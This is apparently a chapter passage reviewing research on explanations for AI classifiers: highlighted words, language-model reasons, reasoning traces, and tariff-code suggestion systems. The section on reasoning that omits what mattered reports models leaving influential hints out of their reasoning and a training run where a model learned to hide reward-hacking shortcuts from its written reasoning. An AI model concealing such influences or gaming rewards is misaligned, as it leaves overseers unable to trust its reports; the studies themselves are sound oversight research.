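Highlights can also annoy people by showing them mistakes they cannot correct. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball", and to judge whether a program would be a useful helper. Each person reviewed 20 emails with the program's labels. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time. In the first run, the program had learned from 16 emails and got five of the 20 wrong. In the second, it had learned from 200 and got two wrong.

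Half of the participants saw three highlighted words per email. The program highlighted the three words in each email whose frequency differed most between hockey and baseball emails. This method reflects how the model works, but it can highlight a typical hockey word in an email labelled "baseball". Some participants could correct or confirm each label, some could name the three words that the program should have used, and the others could give no feedback.

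With the poor model, these shares of participants agreed that they would find it frustrating to use:

| | No feedback | Could name better words |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 50% | 23% |
| Highlights | 73% | 48% |

Highlights raised frustration by about 25 percentage points whether or not people could give feedback, and the chance to give feedback lowered it by about as much with or without highlights. Highlights without feedback were therefore the worst combination, but only because the two separate effects added up. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected highlights to be especially frustrating for people who could not respond to them, but a statistical test found no such interaction. Trust fell with highlights and rose with feedback.

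The participants knew the subject well, and 91% of their own labels were correct. They could easily see that the model had highlighted poor words, and over three-quarters of the words they named themselves were not among the model's three. "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases," one wrote. The program got a quarter of its labels wrong on an easy task, so the drop in trust may have been appropriate. The experiment doesn't show whether highlights helped anyone spot particular errors, because it measured participants' opinions of the program, not whether they accepted individual labels.

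Giving feedback reduced participants' frustration even though the model had not yet changed. The researchers told participants that the model would use their suggestions only after the 20 emails. When the researchers applied the suggestions after the study, the poor model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 84% with corrected labels and about 86% with suggested words. Even among participants who could not give feedback, 53% thought the program would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong.

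With the better model, neither highlights nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. Participants who saw highlights felt they understood the model better. Participants who were asked to name better words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than those who had neither highlights nor feedback.

Letting users give feedback does not always raise their trust in a program. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found that people who corrected the boxes a program had drawn around objects in photographs trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. When the task was to adjust the list of words that identified a text's topic, feedback changed neither trust nor perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because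 people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, but not about whether a box is in the right place. In the text experiments, participants in every group also believed the program became more accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

### When the highlighted word makes no sense

The hockey fans disagreed with the highlighted words because they knew better ones. A highlight can also puzzle readers when the word does help to predict the label but they cannot see why. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) collects such words from classifiers that sort Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. "Problems" points to a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" points to a negative one because buyers of car parts rarely mention the fit unless the part did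 not fit. "Minutes" is positive for car products, where it describes a quick installation, and negative for pet supplies, where it describes how soon the product broke.

People who get no explanation for a highlighted word tend to invent one. Qu and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Hendrik Schuff and others highlighted randomly chosen words in reviews, as if those words had led to the predicted sentiment. Participants made up reasons why the words mattered.

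Qu and colleagues then tested which aids help people interpret puzzling words. They gave 300 people four such words each and asked which sentiment each word predicted, when a reviewer would use it that way, and whether a program should treat it as strong evidence. People without an aid guessed the sentiment correctly half the time, the rate expected by chance. Others saw a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, a set of real reviews containing it, or short typical phrases such as "5 minutes to install". Some saw the chart together with the reviews or the phrases.

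The pie chart alone helped people choose the right sentiment, but they were no better than the unaided group at describing situations that would explain it. They also did not find the chart more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. The reviews alone helped people describe such situations but not choose the right sentiment. People did best with the chart and either the phrases or the reviews. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can lead people to accept that a word matters without understanding why. Participants judged words, not labelled reviews, so the experiment does not show whether the aids would have helped them catch more wrong labels.

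### Why "Chicago" points to a fake review

In a well-known collection of Chicago hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a strong but especially baffling sign that a review is fake. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, used a language model to find the writing habits behind such words.

A logistic regression classifier was trained on 800 genuine reviews by travellers and 800 fake ones by paid writers. The training was repeated ten times on different parts of the collection, and 30 words were highly predictive every time. "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband" pointed to fake reviews, and "Michigan", "bathroom" and "small" to genuine ones. A reader could hardly guess why one place name counts against a review and another in its favour.

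The researchers gave the 30 words to four language models and asked which writing patterns might explain them. According to the answers, fake reviews often use prominent place and brand names, while genuine ones mention specific landmarks and room features. Someone inventing a stay tends to write out the hotel's full name, which includes the city.

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, so Qu and colleagues (2025) checked the patterns against the reviews. Four language models each sorted the reviews with and without the list of patterns, and all four did better with it. The best model improved from 0.59 to 0.66 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed fakes and has a maximum of 1. This was still well below the 0.88 of the simple classifier that had supplied the words. The researchers tested the list as a whole, so individual patterns may still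 be wrong.

They also tried the patterns on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on the words of the Chicago reviews was right about 74% of the time on these reviews, and about 78% of the time when it also used scores for the patterns. The names of these cities were among the strongest signs of a fake in their reviews, as expected from the explanation for "Chicago".

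Eight people then judged four genuine and four fake reviews with the classifier's labels, knowing the classifier could be wrong. They worked first with highlighted words alone and then with a pattern attached to each word. All eight found the words confusing without the patterns. They tried to work out why the program had marked them, but their theories were often wrong and differed from person to person. Once they had the patterns, they began to consider how the review was written. Seven of the eight accepted the patterns that fitted their own rules of thumb and rejected others, and one said a reason raised their confidence only when it made sense.

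Qu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the classifier more selectively with the patterns. They base this on interviews with the eight participants and do not report how many right and wrong labels people accepted with and without the patterns. Everyone also saw the bare words first, so practice may have contributed. In a separate experiment with 220 people, those who had seen the patterns were significantly better at detecting fake reviews on their own than those who had seen only the words. This is stronger evidence that the patterns taught people something about fake reviews, but it does not show how they treat a classifier's labels.

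The patterns don't faithfully describe how the classifier works either. The classifier only has a number attached to the word "Chicago" and cannot recognise name-dropping. The language model adds a reason why the word tends to separate fake reviews from genuine ones. This reason is about the task rather than the classifier, and a reader can use it to check a label. If a review mentions Chicago only to say how long the train from the airport took, the pattern doesn't apply, and she has grounds to doubt the label "fake" that the highlight alone would not have given her.

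People prefer to be told why a word matters. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people labels for possibly fake reviews with two kinds of reasons, highlighted words and short texts by a language model. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better), the average was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust. Ratings of satisfaction, ease of understanding, trust, persuasiveness and help with the decision were so strongly correlated (0.99 for satisfaction and ease of understanding) that they probably reflect one general preference. Only the ratings of mental effort were fairly distinct, and they also favoured the texts, by 0.83. The ratings do not measure whether anyone recognised a wrong label more easily. Several participants suggested combining the two kinds of reasons, and one asked for "a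 short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

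## Reasons written by language models

For the hotel reviews, a simple classifier chose the label, and a language model only commented on it afterwards. An organisation can also have a language model read the input and the classification scheme, and give both a label and a reason in the same response. Whether the reason influenced the label depends partly on which the model writes first.

### The order of label and reason

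A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from the text before it. A sentence can therefore influence only the text after it.

Suppose a city uses a language model to send residents' messages to the right team. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, could read:

> Choose one label for the message below. "Lighting" means that a street lamp is off or flickering. "Obstruction" means that an object blocks a road or path, whatever the object is. First write one sentence about which rule applies, then the label. Message: "The lamp outside number 12 has fallen across the cycle path."

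A good output would give the reason before the label, as in "The lamp blocks the cycle path, and the obstruction rule covers any object. Label: obstruction." If the prompt asks for the label first, the model might choose a label based on the word "lamp" and write "Label: lighting. The message reports a faulty street lamp." That reason reads smoothly, but the model wrote it to fit a label it had already given.

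Let X stand for the message and the rules, R for the reason and Y for the label. When the label comes first, the probability of a particular output is

P(Y | X) · P(R | X, Y).

The reason does not appear in the first factor, so it cannot have influenced the label. It may still name the feature that mattered, but nothing in the procedure makes this likely. When the reason comes first, the probability is

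P(R | X) · P(Y | R, X).

The label now depends on the reason, but it still depends directly on the message too, so the model can write a sensible sentence about the cycle path and then choose "lighting" anyway.

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, remove this second route by splitting the work into two steps. A model first writes a reason from the input, then answers the question from the reason alone. The formula becomes P(R | X) · P(Y | R), and in the city's case the model would not have the resident's message in the second step. Malaviya and colleagues say that this design favours faithful reasons. It does not guarantee them, since nobody can see why the model wrote that particular reason.

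Splitting the task into writing a reason and then answering from it can also lower accuracy, because the second step lacks anything the reason leaves out. Malaviya and colleagues tried five formats for the reason with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. On questions about general texts, it answered 70% correctly without writing a reason and between 54% and 69% from the reason alone, depending on the format. On medical questions, it answered 69% correctly without a reason and between 47% and 70% from the reason alone. A decision tree of yes-or-no questions gave the highest accuracy of any format on the general texts and the lowest on the medical ones.

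When a model bases its answer on a reason, people can correct the reason. Malaviya and colleagues took questions that the model had got wrong in all five formats and asked people to say what was wrong with each reason, without revealing the right answer. The model then rewrote the reason and answered again. Depending on the format, it now got 30% to 39% of the general questions right, but only 9% to 20% of the medical ones, although the people commenting on those worked in health care. In roughly a third to a half of cases, the model failed to use the comment in its new reason. Some programs for tariff codes enforce a stricter order by making the model cite a legal rule before it picks a code.

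Users of chat services often see a third kind of text, based on the long passage of reasoning that many current models write before they answer. This passage is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this trace. The trace can influence the answer, but the summary only describes the trace, and readers cannot tell what it leaves out.

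### Reasoning that omits what mattered

To test whether a trace affected the answer, researchers can cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it, and then let the model finish (*Lie to Me*, 2026). If the city's model still answers "obstruction" after someone has changed its reason to "The lamp is standing but dark", the reason probably had little to do with the label. Studies of hospital coding run similar tests by deleting the passages that a program marks as evidence. According to *Lie to Me*, the results of such tests vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

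A trace can pass these tests and still be incomplete. For example, the resident might end her message with "I suppose this is one for the lighting team", and the model might choose "lighting" because of that remark but write only about the lamp. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and other researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not a sign that the model had included everything that influenced its answer.

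Both models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models mentioned such influences far more often than models that do not write out their reasoning. That comparison tested only hints about the user's opinion. Newer models may do better, but Google found in 2026 that training can make the problem worse.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. In training, a program rewards the model for good solutions, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning,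 while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning is the likely cause.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the announcement of the model, gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run concerned shortcuts, not labels, but something similar could happen with a classifier. If the city penalised its model for every reason that drew a complaint, the model might learn to write reasons that draw fewer complaints while still choosing the same labels.

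### An experiment with answers that people could not check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026) tested how such texts affect readers. The researchers recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and showed each one eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and received three dollars, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

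Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer, one also saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw another model's summary of that trace. The fourth group saw a justification written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was given the problem and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer, also written by DeepSeek V3.

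| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Said it helped them see how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 | 64.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 | 72.4% |

The d′ column, which measures how well people tell right from wrong, is calculated from the first two columns using the formula from signal detection theory.

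The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and justifications make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right, without informing them. Their figures support this for justifications, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about four. The full reasoning, however, raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Measured by d′, it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the arguments for and against did. People shown either the full reasoning or those arguments made about 60% of their decisions correctly, compared with 53% for those who saw only the answer.

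People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. The researchers call this the only format that improved both kinds of decision, although their table shows that the summary also improved both, by smaller amounts. Each group made about 100 decisions on wrong answers, so the margins of error are wide. The statistical tests support two differences. People who saw both sides made more correct decisions overall than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a justification. The tests did not show a clear difference between seeing both sides and seeing the full reasoning.

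Seeing both sides also leads people to reject more correct answers, which matters more when most answers are right than it did in the experiment, where half were wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would accept about 67 right answers and six wrong ones with a justification, and about 61 right answers and five wrong ones with both sides. Showing both sides would therefore stop roughly one more error but cause people to reject about six more correct answers. People might behave differently with a more accurate system.

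On one of the problems, for example, DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly, but the other model still had to argue against the result. It listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but the solution contained none of them. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell that these objections are unfounded.

The researchers also asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 62% with arguments for and against. When they thought they could solve the problem given more time, they judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 64% with the arguments. These figures come from small subgroups. If they hold up, a doctor who recognises a condition and a patient who has never heard of it would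 need different texts about the same diagnosis.

### How a reason can persuade without informing

The last column of the table measures participants' impressions of the texts. The model that wrote the justifications had no access to the reasoning behind the answers, yet in 83% of responses, participants said that its texts helped to show how the AI had reached them. The full reasoning got the lowest rating, although it came from the model that answered. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, participants rated a plausible text above one that was more likely to be faithful.

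Participants' reactions to the full reasoning were still useful. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their decisions were correct. When they did not, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their decisions were correct. Confusing reasoning often accompanied a wrong answer, so readers had some reason to distrust it. A polished justification removes this warning, because a model can write one equally well for a wrong answer.

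The researchers suspect that traces persuade people because they resemble how an expert works through a problem, and that justifications persuade people because companies train language models to satisfy their users. They tested neither idea. The experiment with empty reasons, which Papenmeier and colleagues cite, suggests that the form of a reason also has some effect by itself.

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz describe an experiment at a copying machine in a New York university. Someone with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use the machine. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which tells the listener nothing new, 93% agreed.

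The effect disappeared when the favour was larger. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or an empty one, but 42% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. Langer and her colleagues inferred that people follow a familiar pattern of request and reason when little depends on it, and consider the content when the request is a greater burden. Someone scrolling past a label on another person's post has little at stake, but an importer who has to pay a higher duty because of a label may well notice that its reason is empty.

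Malin Eiband, Daniel Buschek and colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got placebo explanations, which had the form of a reason but gave no information. The placebo group reported about as much trust as the group that got real explanations. The study was small and measured only stated trust, not whether people followed bad recommendations.

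### Tasks in which written reasons helped

Two other experiments from 2026 found clearer benefits, and in both the texts gave people something that they could use.

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict how much one member of an online community trusts another, based on members' earlier ratings of each other. It gave the models rules for this, such as that trust along a chain is only as high as its lowest link. If Ana trusts Ben at level 3 and Ben trusts Carla at level 2, then by this rule Ana trusts Carla at level 2.

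Twenty volunteers with basic mathematical knowledge but no experience of such tasks answered 12 of these questions, each once with a model's step-by-step reasoning and once without. With the reasoning, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence was 25% higher. These are probably relative increases, because participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

Wang and colleagues removed the model's final answer from the explanations so that participants would read them carefully. Participants had to finish the reasoning themselves instead of simply accepting or rejecting a label. The steps were short enough for a beginner to follow on the diagram of ratings and taught the rule along the way. The people in the false-trust experiment could have followed a similar method only if they had known how to integrate by parts.

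The models were right only about two-thirds of the time on this collection of ratings, so some explanations probably pointed to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues do not report how people did in those cases. Everyone also saw each question twice, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Such explanations take time to write, which matters to an organisation with millions of items to label. On another collection of ratings, one model took 4.8 seconds to make a single prediction. When Wang and colleagues put 40 predictions into one request, the request took 12 seconds, but the share of correct predictions fell from 85% to 78%. Answers to large requests often contained no step-by-step reasoning.

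In the second experiment, *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) studied programs that search a set of documents and write an answer from what they find. Participants saw two answers to the same question, one of them better by design, and rated which they trusted more. The weaker answer either covered a single aspect of the topic or used no documents, only what the model had learned in training. Participants then rated the pair again, this time with an explanation under each answer.

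The explanations listed the source passages, linked individual statements to sources, or named aspects of the topic that were missing. For example, a participant might read that a weak answer "has no traceable origin". Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links for individual statements caused 27 of these switches, lists of sources 23, and notes on missing aspects 19.

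Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Participants always gave the rating with explanations second, and may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to react to the new information. Even so, in 135 comparisons they did not prefer the better answer after reading the explanations. Several participants preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice, and one wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions".

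The explanations in this experiment were all true, and they disclosed the faults of the weaker answer. The program could produce them because it had a record of which documents, if any, each answer used. Someone who reads that an answer has no source learns a fact about how it was produced, and can act on that fact even without being able to judge the answer's content. The justifications for the examination problems, by contrast, contained only arguments, which the model wrote to order. The city could use the same approach to show, next to the label "lighting", which of its rules the model had received and whether a member of staff had looked at the message.

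Malaviya and colleagues found that people value this kind of connection to a source. In a second study, readers judged correct answers with reasons in the five formats. Formats that quoted the text and explained the reasoning in depth increased readers' understanding and trust, and readers rated these two properties as the most important. A quotation is also easy to check for a reader who has the text. Every answer in the study was correct, so the study cannot show whether the same formats would help readers notice a wrong one.

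## Tariff codes for imported goods

Importers usually have to declare a code that identifies the goods in a shipment and determines the duty. Programs now suggest these codes, and some quote the rule behind each suggestion. The tariff, which lists the codes, is public, but with its notes it runs to a few thousand pages, and most people who send or order a parcel have never read any of it.

### What the digits mean

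More than 200 customs administrations base their codes on the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. The first two digits of an HS code give the chapter, the first four give the heading, and all six give the subheading. In 0902.10, for example, 09 is the chapter for coffee, tea and spices, 0902 is tea, and 0902.10 is green tea in packets of up to 3 kg. The HS has about 1,200 headings and more than 5,000 subheadings. Countries can add more digits, and the United States uses ten-digit codes.

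Grainger (2024) explains in *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* that every product has, in principle, exactly one correct code, which specialists find by applying six General Interpretive Rules. Rule 1 makes the wording of the headings decisive, together with the notes at the start of each section and chapter. Rule 2 covers unfinished goods and mixtures. If two or more headings fit, rule 3 gives priority to the most specific one. Mixtures and sets go under the heading for the material or component that gives them their essential character, and if that doesn't settle the matter, the heading with the highest number applies. Rule 4 falls back on the heading for the most similar goods, rule 5 covers packaging, and rule 6 applies the same procedure to subheadings.

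The notes in the tariff schedule are binding, and they often move goods out of the chapter where a layperson would look for them. A table may be made of wood, for example, but the notes to the wood chapter exclude furniture. The headings can also surprise people. White chocolate counts as sugar confectionery because it contains cocoa butter but no cocoa, and an electric toothbrush counts as a domestic appliance.

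A seller who has never used the scheme can look up a six-digit code and read its description. To judge whether the code is right, she also needs to know which other headings could cover her product and which notes exclude it. Searching the tariff may not help. When Grainger typed "paper shredder" into the American online tariff, he got 243 results, none of them for an office shredder.

Mistakes can be expensive even for large companies with expert advice. When smartwatches first appeared, countries disagreed about whether they were wireless communication devices, with a duty of 0%, or watches, with a duty of 4% to 10%. A World Customs Organization committee decided in 2014 that they were communication devices. *Classification of Goods Using Text Descriptions With Sentences Retrieval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that this saved the manufacturer about $13 million a year. Before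 that decision, a program could have cited a real tariff heading to support either code.

Experts also disagree over less famous products. Of 6,863 Korean rulings on electrical goods that Lee and colleagues collected, 429 had gone to a council or committee because the case was contentious. Canada's auditor general estimated that importers had misclassified 20% of the goods that entered the country in 2015–16.

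### Parcels that now need a code

Until recently, many small parcels could enter the United States without anyone working out a tariff code. The de minimis exemption waived duty on goods worth up to $800. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) reports more than 1.36 billion such shipments in fiscal year 2024, almost ten times as many as in 2015. The agency's companion rule for couriers and freight, *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026), explains that officers could release many of them based on a cargo list that often did not even identify the contents.

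President Trump suspended the exemption for all countries in the summer of 2025. Goods that arrive by courier or freight must now go through an ordinary entry procedure, which includes tariff classification. For mail, the government first set up an interim procedure with a flat 10% duty that required no tariff code, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Updated Global Guidance for International Mail* (2026), a new procedure replaced it on 24 July 2026. For mail worth up to $2,500, the filer must now list every applicable ten-digit code, the duty rate and the total duty owed.

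Only the owner or purchaser of the goods, or a licensed customs broker, may file. The code also affects which procedure they can use. Since 22 October 2026, for instance, goods subject to certain additional duties can no longer use the simple postal procedure. The agency expects some importers will need to find a broker and notes that many people who order goods online are unfamiliar with customs law.

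The change is unlikely to be temporary. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026) reports that a trade court rejected a challenge to the suspension in August, and Congress has abolished the exemption effective July 2027.

### Three answers for a spool of filament

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3D printer filament to show how a plausible tariff code can be wrong. The filament is 1.75 mm thick and made of polylactic acid (PLA). PLA has its own subheading, 3907.70, but it covers only primary forms, such as granules, powders and liquids. Plastic thread more than 1 mm thick is a monofilament, which belongs under heading 39.16 whatever plastic it is made of, so the correct subheading is 3916.90.

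The owner of the shop asks a program for the code. It might give any of these answers:

| Answer | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|
| "3907.70" | She looks up the code, finds the name of the plastic printed on her own boxes, and accepts it. |
| "3907.70. The product is polylactic acid, which this subheading names. Under rule 3(a), a specific description takes priority over a general one." | She finds the same description and a genuine rule, and has even more reason to accept the code. |
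| "3916.90. Headings 39.01 to 39.14 cover only primary forms, such as granules and powders (chapter 39, note 6). Heading 39.16 covers monofilament thicker than 1 mm." | She can look up the note and the heading, and she knows that her product is a thread 1.75 mm thick. |

The second answer misapplies Rule 3, and she is unlikely to notice. The rule applies only when two headings both cover the product, and the heading for PLA doesn't cover filament. Like the fluent justifications for wrong examination answers, this text would make her more confident without helping her judge whether the code is right.

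The code "3916.90" alone would probably worry her more than the wrong code alone, because the description of 3916.90 mentions only "other plastics". The citation in the third answer solves this problem by replacing a question about the tariff, which she doesn't know, with questions about the product's thickness and form, which she can answer better than a customs officer who has never seen it. She still has to trust that no other note overrides the cited one.

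### Rules and past rulings in the Korean system

Customs officers also need to check codes quickly. The Korea Customs Service receives about 6,000 requests a year from companies that want a ruling before they declare their goods. The average processing time rose from 20.4 days in 2018 to 25.8 days, and electrical goods took 37.2 days. The service worked with researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the Institute for Basic Science to develop a program that suggests codes for these requests. The program gives similar past rulings and sentences from the WCO's explanatory manual as reasons for its suggestions.

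The 2021 version covers the chapter on electrical equipment. It first uses a language model trained on past rulings to predict the heading from the product description. The program then searches the manual's text on that heading for relevant sentences. Finally, a second model predicts the subheading from the description and those sentences.

To choose the sentences, the program calculates

s = Σₘ idf(dₘ) · maxₖ sim(dₘ, mₖ).

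Each d is a term in the product description, and each m is a term in the manual. For every d, the program finds the m closest in meaning, multiplies their similarity (sim) by a weight (idf) that is higher for rarer terms, and adds up the results. Suppose a description contains "camera", with a weight of 1, and "infrared", with a weight of 3. A sentence about digital cameras might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, and so score 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. A sentence about night-vision equipment with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0, so the program picks it first. The program continues until it has covered all the terms it can, and shows at most seven sentences.

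Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,652 rulings from the most recent three months of their data, with and without the sentences:

| | Right heading ranked first | Right subheading ranked first | Right subheading among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sentences | 93.6% | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| With sentences | 93.6% | 89.6% | 93.7% |

Adding the sentences made the first suggestion very slightly more accurate and the list of three slightly less accurate. With them, the right subheading appeared in the top three about as often as the program had found the right heading. The sentences come from the predicted heading, so when that heading is wrong, they probably keep the second model from correcting the mistake.

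The program selects the sentences in the predicted heading that most resemble the product description. These tend to look relevant even when the heading is wrong, as the nearest neighbours of the Kannada numerals did. The formula doesn't check for notes that would exclude the product. Importers also have less access to the manual than customs officers do, because the WCO sells much of its guidance.

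The past rulings have a similar limitation, because the program takes them from the subheading it has predicted. But it shows rulings for three candidate subheadings, so an officer can see whether her product looks more like the goods in the second group than those in the first. The successful experiment with leaves also showed people examples from rival classes. In addition, a ruling gives the officer a decision by her own authority on a comparable product, with its reasons on file.

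The researchers compared the program's sentences with those an expert had quoted in one published example, a camera. Three of the four matched, and the fourth was just the word "PARTS". They also tried the program on eleven undisclosed cases at the customs service, and the right code was among its suggestions in 82% of them. They don't recommend that officers use its confidence scores yet, because their range varied greatly from product to product.

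In *Explainable Product Classification for Customs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended the system to 925 difficult subheadings and had it explain its reasoning in a document for officers. In a test on 5,000 recent requests, its top three suggestions included the right code 93.9% of the time. After a subsequent user study with 32 customs experts, the researchers concluded that the suggestions and reasons together can substantially reduce the time and effort of a review.

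The abstract doesn't report how much time was saved or how often the experts accepted a wrong suggestion. Officers may have been faster because they found the relevant rule sooner or because they checked less, and measuring time can't distinguish between the two. In about six of every 100 cases, none of the three suggestions was right.

The project's website, Institute for Basic Science's *Explainable Product Classification Model*, includes only favourable comments from officers. "The model gave suggestions that I could have missed," one wrote. This helps someone who can judge a suggestion once she sees it. Another officer thought the list of candidates could help to train new staff, but they may find it harder to see when a suggestion is wrong, as Ford and Keane's participants did with the unfamiliar numerals.

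### A Chinese system that quotes the notes

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese customs administration and a technology company, have a language model apply the rules themselves. They found that a model that gets only a product description tends to settle one question correctly, usually the material, and then ignores the rules on form or function. It may also invent codes that don't exist. Their program therefore divides the task into six fixed stages and gives the model the relevant part of the tariff at each one. They demonstrate it with a listing for a stick-on film that protects phone screens:

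1. The model extracts the properties that matter for classification, here a polyurethane plastic, a self-adhesive film and use on phone screens. It sets aside advertising terms such as "matte".
2. Two search methods, one for exact words and one for similar meanings, find about 40 possible headings.
3. The model compares the product with the wording of those headings and keeps about ten.
4. The program adds the notes to the relevant chapters and sections. The model ranks the headings again, may demote one because of a single exclusion, and keeps three. For the film, it prefers 39.19, which names self-adhesive plastic film, to 39.26, which covers other plastic articles.
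5. The model picks a subheading, in this case 3919.90.
6. The model gives its three best codes, each with a confidence score, arguments for and against, the interpretive rules it applied, and word-for-word quotations from the notes.

The notes can influence the model's choice of heading because they come in at stage 4, before it has settled on one. But the final quotations come later, and a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the model chose the code because of it.

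The researchers tested the program on 632 products from an online marketplace, for which specialists had assigned codes. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus model, the first suggestion was right 75.0% of the time at four digits and 64.2% at six. The right code was among the three suggestions 91.5% of the time at four digits and 78.3% at six. At that rate, a shop owner who always took the first six-digit code would be wrong about one time in three, although she might do better if she read the arguments for and against all three suggestions.

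In 102 of the 158 cases where the four-digit heading was wrong, the model had kept the right heading at stage 4 but ranked another above it. It had the relevant notes but misapplied them. One of the products it got wrong was the 1.75 mm PLA filament. The program that Zhang and colleagues built to avoid this error put the filament under 3907.70, and they list confusing material with form in the plastics chapter as a recurring weakness. In the program's usual format, a seller would have received that code with quotations from the tariff beside it.

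### A right code with the wrong rule

When the program and the specialists disagreed, the specialists may sometimes have been wrong. For example, the marketplace code for the phone film was 3926.90, so the test counted the program's better-supported answer as an error. Zhang and colleagues had a second language model assess all 226 disagreements at six digits against the text of the rules, and a human expert then confirmed or overruled each verdict.

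| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Program's code better supported by the rules | 96 |
| Specialists' code better supported | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| Faulty description or label | 13 |

The researchers write that accuracy at six digits rises to about 85.8% if the first and last groups are counted as correct. Their own numbers give 81.5%: the program matched the specialists on 406 of the 632 products, and adding the 96 and 13 in those groups makes 515. The audit also left out the 406 matches, which may include products that both the program and the specialists got wrong.

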